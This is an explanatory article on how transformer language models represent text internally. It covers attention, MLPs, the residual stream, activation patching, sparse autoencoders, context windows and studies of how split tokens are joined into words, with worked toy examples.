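# Tokens and context windows in language models: what each internal vector represents

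## How a transformer turns text into vectors

A large language model is a program that takes in a text and computes the probability of each possible next piece of text. To write an answer, a chatbot picks a next piece, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The standard architecture for these models is the transformer, a type of neural network (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025).

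Inside a transformer, text exists only as vectors, which are lists of numbers. The model keeps one vector for each piece of the input and updates all of them many times before it makes a prediction. Researchers who want to know what a model has computed about a text usually start from these vectors, but it is not obvious whether the vector for the word "bank", for example, describes the word or the text that led up to it. The answer depends on which operations mix the vectors and which process each one separately.

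### Tokens, embeddings and the residual stream

A transformer receives text as tokens. A token is often a word or part of a word, drawn from a fixed vocabulary. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, used a shared vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English and German. A token's position is its place in the sequence, and a model's context window is the set of tokens it can process at once.

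The model first looks up each token in a table that has one row of numbers for each item in the vocabulary. The token's row is its embedding, so "bank" starts from the same numbers in a text about rivers as in a text about savings accounts.

An embedding doesn't record its token's position in the text, and the attention operation described below compares vectors without regard to how far apart their tokens are. The model therefore needs another source of word order. Vaswani and colleagues used sine and cosine functions of each token's position to compute a vector of the same length as the embedding, then added the two together. Learned position vectors worked about equally well, and later designs supply the same information in other ways.

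From here on the model has a running vector at every position. A transformer is a stack of layers (GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96), and each layer consists of an attention step followed by an MLP step. Each step computes something from the current vectors and adds the result to them. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the vectors after layer $i$ are

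$$\mathbf{r}^{(i)} = \mathbf{r}^{(i-1)} + \mathbf{a}^{(i)} + \mathbf{m}^{(i)},$$

where $\mathbf{a}^{(i)}$ is the output of the attention step, $\mathbf{m}^{(i)}$ is the output of the MLP step, and $\mathbf{r}^{(0)}$ is the embedding. (Real models also rescale each vector along the way. They do this at each position separately, so it makes no difference here.)

This running sum is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, preferred this name to the older habit of calling the vectors "embeddings" at every layer, partly because they believed that some of the stream's space at one position is often reserved for information about other tokens. The stream has room for this information because it has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, while the original embeddings mostly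 occupy a small fraction of them. What one layer adds stays in the sum until another layer cancels it. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states in a formal proposition that the stream is the only channel through which parts of the model pass information across layers and positions.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix. This yields a score, or logit, for every item in the vocabulary, and the model converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Elhage and colleagues considered a model with no layers, in which the embedding goes straight to this final multiplication. Such a model can learn only which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often comes after "Barack". To do better, a model needs information from other positions, which only the attention step can supply.

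### The attention step

The unit that does the moving is an attention head. It multiplies the vector $x_i$ at each position by three learned matrices and so obtains a query $q_i = x_iW_Q$, a key $k_i = x_iW_K$ and a value $v_i = x_iW_V$. The query at a position expresses what kind of information that position will draw on. The head compares it with the keys of the other positions, and a close match gives a position a large weight. The value is what the position then contributes. Vaswani and colleagues write the whole operation as

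$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

where the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values of all positions and $d_k$ is the length of a key. The product $QK^{\top}$ contains the dot product of every query with every key. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and divides each by the sum of its row, so that the weights for one position are positive and add up to 1. Without the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, the scores would tend to grow with the length of the vectors, and the softmax would put nearly all the weight on one position.

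Models that generate text add a causal mask. Before the softmax, the model sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which turns the weight of that position into zero. The output of the head at position $i$ is then

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\,v_j,$$

with $\alpha_{ij}$ for the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$. The sum runs over the prefix, meaning all tokens from the start of the input up to and including position $i$. Distance within the prefix is no obstacle, since one attention step connects any two positions directly.

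A weighted average blurs what goes into it, and Vaswani and colleagues acknowledged that this reduces resolution. To counteract the loss, they ran several heads in parallel, eight per layer in their model, each with its own matrices. A final matrix maps each head's output back into the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that every head does two separable things. Its queries and keys determine where information comes from, and its value and output matrices determine which information is moved and in what form. A simple example is the previous-token head, which puts its weight on the position just before. In Anthropic's informal research notes, *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chris Olah says such a head converts a feature "X" at one position into a different feature, "the previous token was X", at the next.

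### "Bank" by hand

A toy model with two-dimensional vectors is small enough to compute on paper. It has one attention head and no position information, and all its weight matrices are identity matrices, so each vector is its own query, key and value. The embeddings are river = (1, 0), savings = (0, 1) and bank = (1, 1).

In the text "river bank", the query for "bank" is (1, 1). Its dot product is 1 with the key of "river" and 2 with the key of "bank". Dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ gives scores of 0.71 and 1.41. Their exponentials are 2.03 and 4.11, so the weights are 0.33 for "river" and 0.67 for "bank". The head returns 0.33 · (1, 0) + 0.67 · (1, 1) = (1.00, 0.67). The model adds this to the vector already at the position of "bank", which gives (2.00, 1.67).

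| Text | Word | Vector before | Attention weights | Head output | Vector after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| river bank | river | (1, 0) | 1 on itself | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| river bank | bank | (1, 1) | 0.33 on river, 0.67 on itself | (1.00, 0.67) | (2.00, 1.67) |
| savings bank | savings | (0, 1) | 1 on itself | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| savings bank | bank | (1, 1) | 0.33 on savings, 0.67 on itself | (0.67, 1.00) | (1.67, 2.00) |

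The two occurrences of "bank" began with identical vectors and now differ. The mask lets the first word, "river", attend only to itself, so its vector is (2, 0) whether the next word is "bank", "boat" or nothing. Without the mask, "river" would give equal weight to itself and to "bank", and its vector would be (2.00, 0.50), which depends on a later word.

The effect accumulates in a model with more layers. In the second layer, the vector of a third word after "bank" can receive information about the river from the vector of "bank", without attending to the position of "river".

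### The MLP step

MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, here a small network that takes in the vector at one position and returns another vector of the same length. In the original transformer it has the form

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\; xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2,$$

and Vaswani and colleagues specify that the model applies it "to each position separately and identically". The numbers that come out of the $\max$ operation are the activations of the layer's neurons. An operation of this sort, whose output at a position depends only on the vector at that position, is position-wise.

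The MLP can respond to context because the attention step has already changed the vectors it receives. Suppose the toy model has a neuron that subtracts the second coordinate from the first and replaces a negative result with zero. Applied to the embedding of "bank", (1, 1), it gives 0 in either text. After the attention step, it gives 0.33 for the "bank" of "river bank" and still 0 for the "bank" of "savings bank". The neuron now distinguishes the two meanings, although its only input is the vector for "bank". Phrases such as "one token at a time" are therefore ambiguous, because they can refer to either the operation or the information in its input.

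### Activation patching

Activation patching, one of two methods that recur in research on these vectors, tests how a vector affects the model's output. The experimenter replaces a vector in one run of the model with the corresponding vector from another run and observes how the output changes.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the procedure with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its internal vectors, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and replaces the vector at one chosen place with the saved one. The experimenter measures how this changes the logits for "Paris" and "Rome". If the output moves towards "Paris", the saved vector carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks. The experimenter then repeats the second run for other layers and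 positions. The swap can replace the whole residual stream at one layer and position, the output of one MLP or attention head there, or even a single neuron.

The toy model shows why the position matters. If we replace the vector of "bank" in "savings bank" after the attention step with (2.00, 1.67), its vector from the "river bank" run, the neuron from the MLP example rises from 0 to 0.33. Replacing the vector of "savings" at the same stage does not change the neuron at "bank". The two texts differ only in their first word, but after the attention step, the difference that affects this neuron is in the vector of the second word.

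A patch reveals only what differs between the two prompts. If the experimenter had used an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence as the source, the same procedure would have located the language of the prompt, not the landmark. Heimersheim and Nanda use the term denoising for putting a vector from an intact prompt into a run on a corrupted one, which tests whether that vector is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The reverse, noising, tests whether the vector is necessary.

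They illustrate the difference between these tests with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A previous-token head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Noising either embedding, the head or the neuron breaks the behaviour. Denoising restores it only at the neuron, because the copied "Nobel" is useless while the embedding of "Peace" is still corrupt. A vector from a late layer also carries what earlier layers computed from the intact prompt. A successful patch therefore shows that the vector contains the information, but gives little evidence of which token the information came from.

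### The sparse autoencoder

The other method is an attempt to list what a vector contains. Single coordinates are seldom useful for this. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Their explanation is that a model represents more properties of its input than it has neurons, and represents each property as its own direction in the space of activations instead of its own coordinate. Researchers call these properties features.

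A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate small network that researchers train to rebuild a model's vectors from a few features out of a large dictionary. Its encoder turns a vector $x$ into a list of feature activations $f$, and its decoder turns the list back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each feature is either off or active to some positive degree. The columns of $W_d$ are the directions of the features, each of length 1, and $b_e$ and $b_d$ are constant offsets. For one vector, the training loss is

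$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the feature activations weighted by the constant $\lambda$. Bricken and colleagues applied this to a layer of 512 neurons and trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features.

The vector (2.00, 1.67) from "river bank" illustrates the penalty. Suppose the autoencoder has three directions: (1, 0) for river, (0, 1) for savings and (0.71, 0.71) for bank. It could rebuild the vector exactly as either 2.00 of river plus 1.67 of savings, with activations summing to 3.67, or 2.36 of bank plus 0.33 of river, with activations summing to 2.69. The penalty favours the second, which has the smaller sum and is also the sensible description.

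Other versions drop the penalty and limit the number of active features directly. For example, *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) uses dictionaries of 16,384 features and limits active features to an average of 20 per token across a batch.

In the standard method, $x$ is the vector from a single position. For their training data, Bricken and colleagues ran their language model on 40 million stretches of text, took the vectors at 250 positions from each, and shuffled them so that every batch mixed vectors from many different texts. The loss has no term that connects a vector with its neighbours, and researchers disagree about whether this assumes too much independence between positions. Luo and colleagues note that the language model's own vectors, in contrast, do integrate the preceding text. When an autoencoder receives (2.00, 1.67), the vector for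 "bank", it does not also receive the vector for "river". It has information about the river only because attention has already added that information to the vector for "bank".

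## What "in isolation" and "as a window" can mean

There are two common descriptions of how a language model handles text, and they seem to conflict. According to one, the model processes each token in isolation. According to the other, it processes a whole window of text at once. The two phrases cover four different claims:

- A step of the model is position-wise: its output at a position depends only on the vector at that position.
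- A vector is token-only: it depends on the token at its own position, and perhaps on the position's number, but on no other token.
- A vector is a prefix vector: it depends on the tokens up to and including its own position, and on no later ones.
- The model forms a single summary: one representation of the whole window.

In a transformer with a causal mask, each embedding depends only on its own token, while each vector in the later layers is computed from the token at its position and the tokens before it. The MLP processes each position separately. The architecture does not require a single vector that summarizes the whole context window.

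### Position-wise steps and token-only vectors

Let $X$ be the matrix of the model's current vectors, with one row for each position. The MLP is position-wise, so changing row 5 of its input changes only row 5 of its output. The same is true of normalisation (the rescaling of vectors between steps) and of the final multiplication that produces the logits.

Even the attention step is mostly position-wise. If $A$ is the matrix of attention weights, one head adds $A\,X\,W_V W_O$ to the residual stream. On the right, $W_V$ and $W_O$ transform each row of $X$ separately, so only $A$, on the left, combines rows. Elhage and colleagues factor attention in the same way.

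Suppose we remove the attention steps from a model. Each vector then starts from its token and perhaps its position, and passes only through steps that act on each position separately. The prediction at position $i$ depends only on the token $t_i$ and the number $i$, so we could compute it once for every possible pair and replace the network with a table of the results. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 2,048 positions, the table would have about 65.5 million rows.

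For many current models the table would be much shorter. *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (Kannekanti, Chavan and Sandilya, 2026) compares three open models of about seven billion parameters: LLaMA 7B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B. All three use rotary position embeddings, which supply word order by rotating the queries and keys inside the attention step. Without attention these models also lose word order, so the table has only one row per vocabulary item.

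Such a table is a bigram model, which predicts the next token from the current one alone. It would continue "river bank" and "savings bank" the same way. More MLP layers could make its entries more accurate but could not make the prediction depend on the word before "bank".

Trained transformers contain something like this table. *Bigram Subnetworks* isolated parts of trained models that are enough for basic next-token predictions. These parts have less than 0.2% of the model's parameters and lie mostly in the first MLP layer. In the full models, the first layer often abruptly shifts the vectors from aligning with the current token to aligning with the next one. A vector can therefore stop representing only its own token very early, even where context plays no part.

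### A window for each position

With attention restored, a position's vector depends on its prefix. The embedding at position $i$ depends only on $t_i$. In the first layer, position $i$ combines the vectors at positions 1 to $i$, so the result can depend on all tokens from $t_1$ to $t_i$. The second layer combines vectors from the same positions, and the prefixes of those positions all lie inside the prefix of $i$. The same argument applies to every further layer $l$, which gives

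$$\mathbf{r}_i^{(l)} = F_i^{(l)}(t_1, \dots, t_i).$$

Each position therefore has its own window, which ends at that position, so only earlier "neighbouring tokens" can influence its vector. In "the bank of the river" and "the bank of England", the vector for "bank" is the same at every layer, because the prefix is "the bank" in both. The model can distinguish the two meanings only at a later position. A researcher will not find the river sense in the vector for "bank" in the first phrase, even if the model handles the whole phrase well.

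Appending a token to a text leaves the earlier vectors unchanged, because the new token is not in any of their prefixes. Replacing the first token may change every later vector.

Software that runs language models exploits this. To process a new token, the model needs the keys and values of the earlier positions, and since these can no longer change, the software stores them in a key-value cache. It does not need the earlier queries, because each query serves only its own position. Kannekanti and colleagues give the size of the cache in bytes as

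$$M = 2\,L\,H\,d_h\,b\,T,$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ the number of heads with their own keys and values, $d_h$ the length of a key, $b$ the number of bytes per number and $T$ the number of stored positions. The factor 2 is for keys plus values. LLaMA 7B has 32 layers and 32 such heads with keys of length 128, and at two bytes per number it needs 2 · 32 · 32 · 128 · 2 = 524,288 bytes, or 512 KiB, for each token. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B let several query heads share the same keys and values, which lowers the cost to 128 and 56 KiB.

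Commercial prices reflect the computation that caching saves. The product page for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 per million input tokens but $0.20 per million tokens read from a cache. The prices for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* are $10 and $1.

### One vector per position, and other designs

The state of a transformer after any layer is a matrix with one row for each position. An input of 10,000 tokens produces 10,000 rows, and later positions can attend to any of them.

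The last row is the closest thing to a summary, because its prefix is the entire input and, after the final layer, it alone determines the next-token probabilities. However, it needs to contain only what that prediction requires, because the model can use the keys and values of all earlier positions again when it processes the next token. Training could still lead a model to collect a summary at some position, so how much of its prefix a vector retains is an empirical question.

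Other kinds of language model combine the four properties differently. An n-gram model predicts the next token from the last $n-1$ tokens, using counts from its training text. With $n = 3$, it looks up "river bank" as one entry in a table. It has no separate vectors for "river" and "bank", so its window is a single item. A plain n-gram model also cannot apply its counts for "savings bank" to "river bank".

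A recurrent network updates one state with each new token,

$$h_i = f(h_{i-1}, t_i),$$

and the state has the same size after 10 tokens as after 10,000. State-space models such as Mamba, a more recent family, also carry a state of fixed size. The state depends on the whole prefix. It is also a single summary, because earlier text can influence later predictions only through it. The reach of such a model is unlimited on paper, but *Block-Recurrent Transformers* (2022) notes that an LSTM, a widely used recurrent network, has difficulty passing information over more than a few hundred tokens.

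BERT, which Google introduced in 2018, is a bidirectional encoder, a transformer without a causal mask. After its first attention step, every vector can depend on the whole input. In "the bank of the river", the vector for "bank" can therefore contain information from the later word "river". Appending a token can also change every vector, which makes the caching used in causal models impossible. BERT still has one vector per token, but to classify a text, users commonly take only the vector of a special token at the start of the input. Training on the classification task pushes the model to put the information needed for classification in that vector.

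In a causal transformer, the first token of an input can attend only to itself, with weight 1, so its vector at every layer is both a token-only vector and a prefix vector. If all inputs begin with the same special token, that token's vector at a given layer is the same in every text.

Yet the rest of the model depends heavily on these vectors. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) reviews the evidence that models give very high attention weights to the first few tokens even when those tokens are irrelevant to the meaning. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, and the first tokens receive the weight that is not useful elsewhere. Performance collapses when a mask hides these tokens, which researchers call attention sinks. A large attention weight on the first token therefore doesn't show that its vector contains much information about the text.

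| Model | Position-wise steps | Token-only vectors | Prefix vectors | Single summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram model | All | Yes | Yes, but only the last token has any effect | No context to summarise |
| n-gram model, n > 2 | None; one lookup for n − 1 tokens | No | Limited to the last n − 1 tokens | Yes, one table entry |
| Recurrent or state-space model | All except the state update | Embeddings only | Yes | Yes, a state of fixed size |
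| Causal transformer | All except the mixing in attention | Embeddings, and the first position at every layer | Yes | Not required |
| Bidirectional encoder | All except the mixing in attention | Embeddings only | No, vectors depend on the whole input | Not required |

### How far back a position can reach

The receptive field of a vector is the set of input tokens that can affect it. With full causal attention, this is the whole prefix. Sliding-window attention, a variant that uses less compute, lets each position attend only to the latest $w$ positions, including itself.

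Information can still travel further than $w$ positions, because it can move again in each layer. Take $w = 3$. In the second layer, position 10 attends to the vectors at positions 8, 9 and 10. The vector at position 8 has already drawn on positions 6 and 7 in the first layer, so position 10 can now depend on the five tokens from 6 to 10. Every layer extends the reach by $w - 1$ positions. After $L$ layers, the receptive field contains

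$$L(w-1) + 1$$

positions, or the whole prefix if that is shorter. *LT2* (2026) proves the formula by induction for a model that applies one windowed layer repeatedly, and the argument is the same for a stack of different layers.

Mistral 7B has 32 layers and a window of 4,096 tokens, which gives a span of 32 · 4,095 + 1 = 131,041 positions. The paper *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles et al., 2023) reports approximately 131,000 tokens, using the slightly rougher product 32 · 4,096.

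This number is an upper limit on dependence. Some researchers use "receptive field" for a different quantity. *Dissecting Transformer Length Extrapolation via the Lens of Receptive Field Analysis* (2022), for example, defines it as the size of the input region that contributes most to the output, which has to be measured.

In Mistral 7B the two quantities can differ greatly. Kannekanti and colleagues hid a five-digit number in filler text, between 3,600 and 4,600 tokens from the end of the prompt, and asked for it at the end. The model retrieved the number in all 72 trials where the distance was at most 4,089 tokens and in none of the 62 where it was at least 4,098. When they turned off the sliding window and left the weights unchanged, retrieval succeeded at every distance they tried in prompts of about 8,000 tokens, so the sliding-window mask caused the failures. Two layers would have been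 enough to relay the number across the boundary, but the model did not relay it in usable form. *Block-Recurrent Transformers* offers a plausible reason, which is that it is harder for a model to learn to use information that takes several attention steps to arrive.

The relay does sometimes work. In *Thinking Outside the Box*, DeLise and Cromelin (2026) tested it with an easier task. They ran five models with a cache that kept only the latest 512 positions and placed a secret code shortly before that range. At the end, they compared the logits of four candidate answers, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. With the code's own keys and values no longer in the cache, the right answer still had the highest logit in 97% of trials for Mistral 7B and 100% for Muse Glimmer, a model from Meta. The figure was 82% for Llama 3.1 8B, and 47% and 32% for two small Qwen2.5 models.

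The information must have survived in the vectors of later positions, which the model had computed while the code was still available. When DeLise and Cromelin recomputed the last 512 tokens from the raw text, the information was gone. A cached vector still depends on the prefix it was computed from, even after the software has deleted part of that prefix.

The results for Mistral probably differ because the tests did. Choosing among four one-token answers requires much less surviving information than writing out five digits. DeLise and Cromelin also used a shorter window and a version of the model tuned to follow instructions. In another experiment, they moved the code 32 to 256 tokens beyond the cache. When the instruction defining the code was less than 512 tokens before it, Muse Glimmer still averaged 95.4%, but Mistral fell to 54.2%.

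### Maximum and effective context windows

The context window a developer advertises is a maximum. OpenAI lists 1,050,000 tokens for GPT-6 Astra, with at most 922,000 of input and 128,000 of output. The two limits add up to the total because generated tokens also occupy positions in the window. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, has a window of 1 million tokens. Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 31B, whose weights anyone can download, accepts up to 256,000.

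A token inside the maximum window belongs to the prefix of every later position, but the model may still use it poorly. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models on questions about documents, with contexts of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points at the longer length, although the comparison used the best temperature and hardware platform for each model at each length. Three Llama models lost more than 25 points. Much of the decline came from models inventing answers about things that are not in the documents. For GLM 4.5 Air, the rate of such answers rose from 3.4% to 12.4%.

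Newer models show the effect at much shorter lengths. In *General Decision Models* (2026), the accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 fell as the context grew from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. Both models did worst when the relevant sentence was near the middle of the context.

A model's effective window, the length up to which it performs a given task well, also depends on how difficult the task is. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested models such as GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 on inputs of 128,000 tokens or more. The models did quite well on several of the basic tasks, but their scores fell sharply on harder versions.

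A wider attention mask does not necessarily lengthen the effective window. Kannekanti and colleagues tested whether Mistral 7B could retrieve a number from prompts of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. With its sliding window turned off, the model failed every trial, even when the number was only about 1,650 tokens from the end. With the window on, it retrieved every number that fell inside the window. The model's listed context length is 8,192 tokens, so full attention over longer prompts probably involved distances between tokens that did not occur in its training.

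### Hybrid and sparse-attention models

Many recent models use full attention in only some of their layers. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) lists Qwen3.5, Gemma 4, gpt-oss and Kimi-K3 as such hybrids. Their other layers use either sliding windows or linear attention, which has a fixed-size state. These designs still have position-wise MLPs, token-only embeddings and prefix vectors, and appending a token still doesn't change any earlier vector. They differ in how a position accesses its prefix, and in linear layers this changes the answer about a single summary.

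In windowed hybrids, the limit of $L(w-1)+1$ positions does not apply. The first layer of *InfiX-V1* (2026) has full attention, and another full layer follows every three windowed ones. Every vector that enters a windowed layer can therefore depend on its entire prefix, though the windowed layer itself cannot directly access distant positions. This loss of direct access lowered performance when the developers replaced three out of four full layers with windowed ones, but they largely made up for it by giving the windowed layers more key-value heads and longer keys and values.

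Sparse attention can also skip positions inside the prefix. *LT2* describes a pattern called PowerAttention, in which each position attends to its local window and to the positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on places back. Information from a token 13 places back can then reach it in three layers, since 13 = 8 + 4 + 1. The receptive field grows exponentially with the number of layers instead of linearly.

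Linear attention departs further from the standard design. As *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) explains, it replaces the weighted sum over all earlier values with a recurrent state. In the simplest version, with queries, keys and values as row vectors, the state is a matrix $S$ that the layer updates at each position:

$$S_i = S_{i-1} + k_i^{\top} v_i, \qquad o_i = q_i S_i.$$

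Take the toy embeddings river = (1, 0) and bank = (1, 1), with each vector again serving as its own query, key and value. After "river bank", the state is

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the output at "bank" is (1, 1)$S$ = (3, 2). We get the same result by adding the two values with their raw dot products, 1 and 2, as weights. The state consists of four numbers after two words and would still consist of four after a million. Practical versions add rules for letting old content decay or for overwriting it.

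Each linear layer therefore does form a single summary of the prefix, because within that layer later positions can draw on earlier text only through $S$. The residual stream still has one vector per position, and the full-attention layers can retrieve information from any of them. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) found that linear layers were good at factual knowledge and at tasks with very short contexts, but that models needed attention to recall information from more than a few hundred tokens back. The paper predicts that even with much longer training, linear layers are unlikely to replace more than sliding-window attention over a few thousand tokens.

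## How neighbouring tokens are joined into words

The tokenizer of Llama 2, an open model family from Meta, splits the word "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". The embedding of "astern" contains no information about compass directions. A vector can represent the whole word only after attention has brought in information from the other fragments. Because a causal mask prevents each position from attending to later ones, the position of "astern" is the first that can depend on all four fragments.

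Researchers call the joining of neighbouring tokens into words detokenization. It is convenient for testing how context enters a vector, because many words also have a single token in the vocabulary. A researcher can split such a word into fragments and compare the vector at the last fragment with the vector the model computes for the intact word.

### Whole words at the last fragment

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) split single-token words at random, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and gave the fragments to Llama2-7B. At each layer, they compared the vector at the last fragment with every row of the embedding table. At layer 15, the closest row belonged to the original word in more than 80% of cases. When they introduced typos instead, the closest row belonged to the correctly spelt word in about 40% of cases.

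Words that the tokenizer always splits have no vocabulary entry of their own. Kaplan and colleagues took the vector from the last fragment of each such word and inserted it into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out all the word's fragments from that single vector in 64% of cases. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector led the model to repeat the word.

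The individual tokens of a multi-token word or name become harder to detect in the vector at its last token. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take one internal vector as input, to predict the token at that vector's position or a nearby one. At the last token of a split word, or of a name such as "Star Wars", accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers for both the current and previous tokens. Other tokens did not show this drop, and for single-token names the probes recovered the previous token at rates near 100%. Feucht and colleagues call this effect token erasure and suggest that a representation of the whole expression overwrites its parts.

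They also used the effect to search for expressions that a model treats as units. For a sequence of $n$ tokens from position $p$ to position $q$, their erasure score is

$$\psi_{p,q} = \frac{1}{1+2n}\Big(\delta(q,0) + \sum_{t=p}^{q}\;\sum_{i=-2}^{-1} s(t,i)\,\delta(t,i)\Big).$$

Here $\delta(t,i)$ is the drop, between layers 1 and 9, in the probability that a probe at position $t$ gives to the correct token at position $t+i$. The sign $s(t,i)$ is $+1$ if that token lies inside the sequence and $-1$ if it lies outside. A sequence scores highly if the vector at its last position loses information about which token is there, and the vectors at its positions lose information about one another's tokens but not about the text before the sequence.

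The score is poor at detecting split words and names. In 500 Wikipedia articles, 44.9% of the sequences it identified for Llama-2-7b were split words or names, but it found fewer than 2% of all the split words there. For Llama-3-8b, only 5% of the sequences it identified were split words or names. Erasure is therefore clear on average but weak evidence about any single word. It also affects only one position, so later positions can still attend to the unaffected vector at "Star".

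### Two ways to split "advanced"

These experiments show that a word-level representation forms, but say less about which parts of the model build it. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, addressed this with 8,933 English words that Llama2-7B can receive as one token. They ran the model on the intact word and on artificial splits into two fragments. Their measure of success, canonicity, is the cosine similarity between the two resulting vectors at the second-to-last layer:

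$$\text{canonicity} = \frac{\mathbf{r}_{\text{split}}\cdot\mathbf{r}_{\text{whole}}}{\lVert\mathbf{r}_{\text{split}}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{r}_{\text{whole}}\rVert},$$

where $\mathbf{r}_{\text{split}}$ is the vector at the last fragment and $\mathbf{r}_{\text{whole}}$ the vector of the single token. A value of 1 means that they point in the same direction. They avoided the final layer because it reshapes the vector for next-token prediction.

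Canonicity predicts whether the model's most likely next token after a split word will be the same as after the intact word. The two matched 78% of the time in the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, and 24% of the time in the lowest fifth.

The word "advanced" illustrates the difference. Split into "ad" and "vanced", it leads to almost the same predictions as the intact word, including "technology" and the fragment "manufact". Split into "advance" and "d", it leads to "raft" and "iet", which would complete "draft" and "diet". The model apparently processes the "d" as the start of a new word. The split that looks natural to a human reader is the one that fails. Two more words follow the same pattern:

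| Input | Canonicity | Most likely next tokens |
|---|---|---|
| shown | (reference) | in, on, below |
| sh + own | 0.96 | in, on, below |
| show + n | 0.29 | ights, roll, eth |
| median | (reference) | household, income, sal |
| med + ian | 0.92 | et, income, of |
| media + n | 0.26 | ation, in, ama |

When "shown" is split into "show" + "n", the vector at "n" does not represent the word, even though "n" and the text before it contain all the information needed to do so.

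### Attention carries, the MLP combines

To find out which components are responsible, Busigin and Pinter paired split words so that one split succeeds and the other fails. In 6,409 pairs the words share their last token, as in "po" + "or" (canonicity 0.91) and "err" + "or" (0.48). In another 6,254 pairs they share their first token, as in "fo" + "lder" (0.94) and "fo" + "od" (0.51).

They then used activation patching, copying the output of one component from the successful run into the failed run at the last fragment. If the patch works, the final vector for "err" + "or" should move towards the model's vector for "poor". They report how much of the distance it covers. In one set of measurements, similarity to the successful word was 0.44 without a patch, 0.69 with it and 0.91 in the successful run itself, so the patch closed

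$$\frac{0.69-0.44}{0.91-0.44} \approx 53\%$$

of the gap.

That patch replaced the attention output in layer 1. The paper counts layers from zero, so this is the second layer of the model. Patching any component in layer 0 had no effect, and patching attention in later layers had little. The table gives the share of the gap that each layer-1 patch closes:

| Pair | Same in both runs | Patch attention output | Patch MLP output |
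|---|---|---|---|
| po + or / err + or | Last token | 53% | Less than 53% |
| fo + lder / fo + od | First token | 1% | 53% |

In the "poor"/"error" pair, the last token is "or" in both runs, so both start from the same embedding at that position. Any later difference there must come from the first token, and only attention can move information between positions. The MLP's role is harder to isolate in this pair because its input already includes the information attention moved from the first token.

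The "folder"/"food" pair removes this problem. Attention delivers information about "fo" in both runs, and its outputs are nearly identical (average cosine similarity 0.95), so exchanging them changes almost nothing. The runs differ in the embedding of their last token, which the MLP combines with the information about "fo". The MLP's output moves the failed run towards the successful word. Some of the 53% may come from what the MLP computes about "lder" alone, since the patch transfers that too.

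Attention also moves information between words that need no joining, so the effect might not be specific to split words. Busigin and Pinter tested this with 1,000 sequences of two ordinary words, paired so that both end in the same word, as in "the cat" and "a cat". These sequences have no single-token version, so the researchers measured similarity to the source run's own late vector. On this measure, the layer-1 attention patch closed 6.2% of the gap for ordinary words and 50.8% for split words. In another control, they patched in the attention output from an unrelated split word, which closed only 8%.

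Three of the attention heads in layer 1 account for 39% of the gap when patched together, and almost all of their effect comes from the value vectors at the first fragment. Their outputs point only very slightly towards the embedding of the whole word, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.053. Attention adds information about "po" at the position of "or", from which the MLP can build a representation of "poor".

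### Lookup or gradual composition

Kaplan and colleagues had already proposed a similar account, in which attention gathers a word's fragments and the MLPs then retrieve the word from an inner lexicon. They have strong evidence that the MLPs are necessary. For words split into fragments, such as "eat" + "ing", they deleted the MLP outputs that matched the whole word, in about 5% of the layers. The share of words they could recover fell from 85% to 18%, while deleting the same number of random MLP outputs had little effect.

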